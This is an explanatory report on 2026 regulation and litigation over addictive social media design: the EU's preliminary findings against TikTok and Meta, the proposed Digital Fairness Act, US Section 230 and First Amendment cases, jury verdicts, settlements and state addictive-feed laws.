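On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), and on 10 July it made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. The table compares the accusations in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

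| | TikTok | Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender | The same four |
| Evidence the company allegedly disregarded | How long minors use the app at night, and how often users open it | How long minors use the apps at night, and how tuning formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use |
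| Changes the Commission wants | Disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make the recommender less focused on engagement |

The Commission says it examined the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It has published its conclusions but not the internal data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' figures show compulsive use or merely heavy use. Teenagers' late-night use of TikTok, for example, could result from compulsion or from trouble sleeping.

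In both cases the Commission argues that a constant supply of new content shifts the user's brain into "autopilot mode". This describes a habit better than an addiction, since acting without thinking defines a habit. The difference matters less in law than in medicine, because the DSA requires companies to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok did too little about a risk it should have taken seriously, but not that it gave anyone a disorder.

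The DSA, however, mentions behavioural addiction only in its preamble and does not forbid infinite scroll or any of the other features. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and suggests the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The law leaves companies some choice of measures, so Meta could argue, for instance, that other safeguards would reduce the risk just as well. Its case would be weaker if, as the Commission alleges, it never properly considered autoplay and infinite scroll in its risk assessments.

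The Commission also thinks the companies' current safeguards don't work. It says that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, including the ones Meta turns on by default for teenagers, and that parental controls require time and technical skill from parents. Time limits clearly reduced use in *Digital Addiction*, but those limits were harder to escape, because participants could not loosen them until the next day and many had to wait for an extension. The results suggest that a time limit can work if ignoring it is inconvenient enough, but a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to build one like that.

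TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Legal researcher Cecilia Isola told him that minor changes were unlikely to satisfy the Commission because it had already judged TikTok's screen-time limits insufficient. She added that earlier cases had taken a year or more.

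Both findings appear to have remained preliminary in early December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) estimates in *EU* that Meta's maximum fine would be around $12 billion. A separate inquiry into whether Instagram's and Facebook's recommenders create rabbit holes was still open in July. Meta also faced similar accusations in the United States, where it settled a case over addictive features on 26 August (Mackiewicz, 2026, *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’*).

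The changes the Commission wants could also provide some of the missing evidence. Meta could introduce screen-time breaks for a random half of its European users before the rest, and then turn off autoplay and infinite scroll in the same way. Comparing how long people stayed with how long they had wanted to stay would show which change helped. The Commission's published demands do not require such a test.

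### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would apply to addictive design well beyond the largest platforms. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) states that this act and the KIDS Act would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding articles. In December 2023 the European Parliament had called for legislation on addictive design. According to EUbusiness, MEPs wanted the Commission to examine and prohibit harmful techniques such as infinite scroll and default autoplay, and to create a digital "right not to be disturbed".

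The proposal is milder for adults. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let them switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be expected to do so. 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, summarises press accounts of the draft, which list examples such as autoplay, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and rewards for using an app many days in a row. The right to switch features off would also cover AI chatbots that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. Whether it covers personalised feeds depends on how regulators and courts interpret "compulsive".

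The Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would let the Commission itself enforce the rules in large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. The Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the Act and may change it. Companies would have 12 months to comply once it entered into force.

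*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. This helps to explain how a consumer law can deal with free apps. A user who watches another hour of videos pays nothing, but the app has influenced a decision that earns the company advertising money.

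The main dispute is about defaults. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had asked for features that maximise time or spending to be off until the user chooses them. Its policy adviser, Domínguez de Olazábal, welcomes the EU proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) but argues that it still leaves too much to users.

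The evidence partly supports that criticism. Most participants in *Digital Addiction* used the time limits, but they had joined a study and researchers had shown them the tool. Fewer people would probably use an option buried in a settings menu, and those least able to control their use may be the least likely to look for it. Turning the features off by default would help such people and barely inconvenience others, since anyone who likes autoplay could turn it back on. The Commission asks for this in its case against Meta, so the proposed law would require less on this point than the Commission thinks existing law already does.

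Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission's public consultation that existing EU law already covers these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The Brussels think tank grants that the argument has "surface appeal". The DSA bans deceptive interfaces, but endless scrolling is not deceptive, and the duty to reduce systemic risks applies only to the largest platforms. TikTok's position is also awkward because the company denies breaching the existing law in the case that applies it to addictive design.

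ITIF's objection to the definition is harder to answer. It argues that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, the label could apply to books and television. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission had in its consultation counted a design as addictive if it leads people to stay online longer, and pay more, than they meant to. This is close to what Allcott and colleagues call a self-control problem, and researchers can at least measure it by asking people about their intentions beforehand. But a thriller can also keep people reading longer than they intended. The test would need a threshold for how large or harmful the gap between intended and actual use must be, and no clinical manual supplies one for social media.

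The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole Act would benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved. According to 张, it also estimates that the Act would cost companies €678 million a year and prevent €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. If those losses are spread evenly, the Act would prevent roughly €8 to €9 billion a year, and time saved would account for more than a third of the annual benefit. These figures also cover subscription traps, misleading prices and other practices, so they do not show how much an off switch for autoplay would be worth.

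## American lawsuits over recommended content and over addictive feeds

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's Digital Services Act, so Americans who blame a feed for harm have mostly gone to court. Suits over violent or extremist content that a platform recommended have nearly all failed. Suits over how a company built its feed did much better in 2026, producing a $6 million jury verdict and a settlement worth up to $18 billion. Both kinds of case depend on the distinction between design and content, which is fairly clear for autoplay but much less clear for the recommender.

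### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya refugees' appeal, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. Congress passed the law in 1996, partly in response to a New York ruling that an online service was responsible for a user's post because it moderated its forums. Companies remain liable for what they write themselves and for conduct other than publishing. Most courts that have considered recommendations agree with the Ninth Circuit that choosing and ordering posts is part of publishing.

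The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech, including through damages awarded by its courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back for fuller analysis. But the majority, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, held that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

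A footnote set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of their own. Engagement-based ranking comes close to that description, but most real feeds also apply moderation rules.

### Suits over what a platform recommended

The Supreme Court came close to ruling on recommendations in two cases about Islamic State. In November 2015 the group's gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos to people likely to be drawn to them. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, one of 39 people murdered at an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook with a similar argument.

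In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Istanbul case, the court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding an attack requires knowing and substantial help. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching any video with anyone likely to watch it. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided the same day, the court found that the family's complaint had little chance under that standard, so it declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

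An algorithm's neutrality is a good reason to doubt that a company meant to help terrorists, but it doesn't show that the help was small. Software that has no concept of Islamic State can still identify which viewers finish the group's videos, just as TikTok's can find people who linger on sad ones.

In June 2015, the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston. In *M.P. v. Meta*, a daughter of the murdered pastor alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by showing him racist material because it held his attention. She argued that this was a product defect. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in February 2025. It held that Section 230 applied because arranging posts is a publisher's work even when software does it, and that she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused the shooting. Roof had written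 that his views changed after he searched Google for a phrase about "black on white crime". The Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal in October 2025.

*Anderson v. TikTok* is the main exception. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died in 2021 after attempting the "blackout challenge", a stunt that had appeared on her For You page. In August 2024 the Third Circuit revived much of her mother's lawsuit. Relying on *Moody*, the court reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression, then the recommendation was TikTok's speech, and Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had searched for the challenge. It did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

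This reasoning may help plaintiffs less than it seems to, because TikTok can claim First Amendment protection for its own speech. A New York court soon considered that point in the case over the Buffalo shooting.

### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron murdered ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo. He later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Survivors and relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and several other companies. According to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), they alleged that the platforms had radicalised the teenager by recommending racist and violent content, and that addictive features had kept him on them to see it.

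A trial judge let the suits proceed in March 2024. An intermediate court reversed that decision by three votes to two in July 2025, relying on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. On that approach, Section 230 protects the company if the recommendation passes on a user's message, and the First Amendment protects it if the recommendation is the company's own message. The First Amendment argument is less secure than the Section 230 one, because *Moody* left open whether ranking purely by users' behaviour is expression.

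New York's highest court also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, on 23 November 2026. But its reason for dismissing the claims against Meta, YouTube and Reddit was different. It held that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they had designed their platforms, so it did not decide whether Section 230 protects their recommenders. It also left open whether a social media platform is a product under product liability law, one of the questions listed in the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026). The court upheld the dismissal of claims against other defendants, including Discord and 4chan, under Section 230 because the plaintiffs had not identified those services' addictive features.

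Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote, and her opinion was more favourable to future plaintiffs than the result. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, reports that she agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged harmful, addictive design, so four of the seven judges took that view. She disagreed with the dissenters about the outcome because Gendron had planned the murders carefully, and because the plaintiffs accepted that racist content was a necessary link between the design and the killings. A footnote limits the ruling to cases where addictive features allegedly harmed an attacker rather than the people suing.

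A court can find an attack unforeseeable even if a recommender made it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 200 million users, and that two of them would commit a massacre without its recommender and five would with it. The recommender then accounts for three of the five attacks, but the company could hardly have identified those five users in advance.

Compulsive use is far more common, so companies can foresee it more easily. If a design raised the share of teenagers who cannot stop scrolling from 6% to 10%, its maker could expect to harm one teenage user in 25. But the design would have caused the problem for only four in ten of the teenagers who had it, so a teenager who sued would still need evidence about her own case.

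### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or K.G.M., brought the first such case to reach a jury. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The harms she alleged included depression, anxiety, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

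Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to avoid Section 230. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had accepted this approach in 2023, reasoning that such features could harm users whatever they watched. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees similar lawsuits in federal court, considered much the same features but disagreed about which were design. She allowed product claims about weak parental controls and age checks but held that Section 230 barred those about endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use.

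On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million as punishment. YouTube had argued that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta maintained that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

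A substantial factor need not be the only or main cause, so Meta's point does not contradict the verdict. The finding also covers the companies' negligence as a whole, so it does not show how much the recommender contributed compared with autoplay or notifications. Researchers have barely measured this either.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Neither notice set out the arguments, but the companies' lawyers had often objected during the five-week trial that questions were straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). An appeal on that ground could decide whether thousands of similar suits survive.

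### Settlements and other trials in 2026

No second Los Angeles jury reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Jury selection began on 28 October for two more plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. They blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that led to depression and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both of them, Meta settled with the second plaintiff by 30 October, and Snap ended the trial by settling on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

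The largest settlement came in a federal case that state governments brought against Meta. The states accused the company of building features that drive compulsive use by young people and of misleading the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General. A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled with nearly every state eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the court approved the deal the same day.

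By default, the settlement will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. Their feeds will also close from midnight to 6 a.m. by default. The settlement is milder on ranking: Meta will let teenagers choose a feed that its recommender does not personalise and will periodically remind them of the option, and parents can make it compulsory. The time limit seems the more effective measure, because even the self-imposed limits in *Digital Addiction* worked and these will be harder to escape, whereas few teenagers are likely to choose a feed that suits them less well.

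*Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, objects that Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising and so from young people's attention. The criticism is fair about ranking, though a firm daily limit reduces exposure to any ranking.

About $5.3 billion of the settlement money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and making a matching payment, according to *Meta will pay $18 billion for teen safety* (Rao, 2026). Meta has a commercial interest in its rivals adopting limits, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Shared limits may also be good for teenagers, who find it easier to leave an app if their friends leave too. The privacy group EPIC points out that the settlement does not affect the suits by individuals and school districts.

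New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and won two cases against Meta. In the first, the state alleged that Meta's platforms were a "breeding ground" for predators and that the company had failed to disclose what it knew about addiction, as TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports. A jury set a penalty of $375 million in March. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its apps, finding that the company had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people. Meta said it would appeal.

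The second case produced a far larger sum, $25 billion, but it was mainly about privacy. A jury found nearly 44 million violations of consumer law. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge calculated the maximum penalty at $219.5 billion and then reduced it. Reports differ on what the jury decided about hateful content. Claims Journal says the jury found that Meta had misled users about how it handles hate speech. But *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Both could be right if the jury accepted some of the state's examples and rejected others.

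Deception claims are promising for states because they target a company's own statements, which Section 230 does not cover. But they would fail against a platform that openly admitted that its ranking spreads hatred, because it would not have deceived anyone.

### State laws on addictive feeds

New York and California also passed laws in 2024 that restrict recommenders directly. Both forbid platforms to give children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The laws count a feed as addictive if it recommends or orders users' posts based, even partly, on information associated with the user or the user's device. They make exceptions for things like search results and posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

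The definition doesn't mention compulsion, how long people watch or whether the feed ever ends. The table shows how it applies to some invented feeds for a 15-year-old.

| Feed | "Addictive" under the definition? |
|---|---|
| Endless videos chosen from the user's viewing history | Yes |
| Ten posts a day chosen from the user's viewing history | Yes |
| An endless run of the site's most popular videos, with autoplay | No |
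| Endless posts from followed accounts, newest first | No |

The second feed would be hard to overuse, while the third could keep many teenagers up late. The definition is practical because a regulator can check what data a feed uses more easily than whether it is compulsive. Some evidence also supports it. In a 2020 experiment, a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook, though the participants were adults.

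These laws restrict the use of personal data, and therefore the personalisation that Pariser blamed for filter bubbles. They are the closest American law comes to a rule against filter bubbles, although they protect only children and legislators justified them by addiction. Judging by the same Facebook experiment, they would probably have little effect on political variety. They could do more against the narrowing that audits found on TikTok, because a feed that may not use viewing history can't recommend more videos about self-harm because someone lingers on them. However, a boy who follows only misogynistic accounts would still see little else.

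California's law was the first to go to court. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that it violated the First Amendment. At the end of 2024, a federal judge blocked some other parts of the law but let the rule on feeds stand. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block that rule too, though it did block a requirement to hide like counts by default. Citing the distinction in *Moody*, it reasoned that an algorithm is probably protected speech if it promotes a platform's own message, but probably not if it only responds to users' behaviour. Since that depends on how each company's software works, NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges in November 2025.

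To defeat the law in these challenges, the companies have an interest in showing that their ranking expresses their own judgement. That position is awkward in a case like *Anderson*, where they would rather show that the ranking only passes on what users post, so that they can use Section 230. The Ninth Circuit does not follow the Third Circuit's reasoning, so for now the companies can make both arguments in different courts.

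California's law currently protects users whom a platform knows to be children. From 1 January 2027, it will also require platforms to make reasonable efforts to determine users' ages. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025.

### Whether design can be separated from content

The companies' basic objection is that a feed's design cannot addict anyone without its content. Infinite scroll would indeed not keep a teenager awake if Instagram showed only dull posts, but this does not show that infinite scroll is harmless, because an outcome can need two causes. Similarly, a landlord may be responsible for an injury caused by a loose stair carpet, even though the carpet injures nobody until someone walks on it.

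A better test is to change the feature while keeping the posts the same. When researchers turned off autoplay for Netflix users, people watched less even though the same programmes were available, so autoplay contributed to their viewing. Courts could also apply this test to notifications or infinite scroll. It does not work for the recommender, because changing how a recommender ranks posts changes which posts people see. A user who says the algorithm kept them watching may be describing the same event as one who says it showed them things they wanted to watch.

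Plaintiffs can reply that engagement-based ranking applies the same formula to cooking videos and racist ones, so they are objecting to the formula and not to any message. The distinction is reasonable, though it reverses the argument from *Taamneh*, where the fact that the algorithm treated all content alike helped to excuse the companies. Plaintiffs in the addiction cases make that fact part of their accusation.

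The harm the plaintiff suffered also matters. Someone can lose sleep watching any kind of video, but an eating disorder is more likely to depend on what the videos show. The table applies both tests to four possible complaints.

| Complaint | Would a remedy change which posts people see? | Does the harm depend on what they show? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay kept a girl awake until 3 a.m. | Not directly | Very little |
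| Personalised ranking kept her awake | Yes | Very little |
| Personalised ranking gave her hundreds of extreme dieting videos | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended racist videos led a man to murder strangers | Yes | Yes, and on his own decision to kill |

The first complaint is about design and the last is largely about content. The middle two are harder to classify and are the most relevant to recommenders. Kaley's claim of body dysmorphia and the eating disorders in the second Los Angeles case at least partly resemble the third complaint. Halligan's point that content is a necessary link could therefore apply to some addiction cases too, although she also had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health.

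European regulators have less need to separate design from content, because the Digital Services Act covers harm from a platform's design whether or not it depends on content. The Commission could use the same law to accuse TikTok of addictive design in February and, in November, of repeatedly showing harmful themes. American plaintiffs, by contrast, have a strong incentive to describe any harm as addiction, because that gives them the best chance of avoiding Section 230. The Buffalo families did so even though the harm they suffered was a racist massacre.
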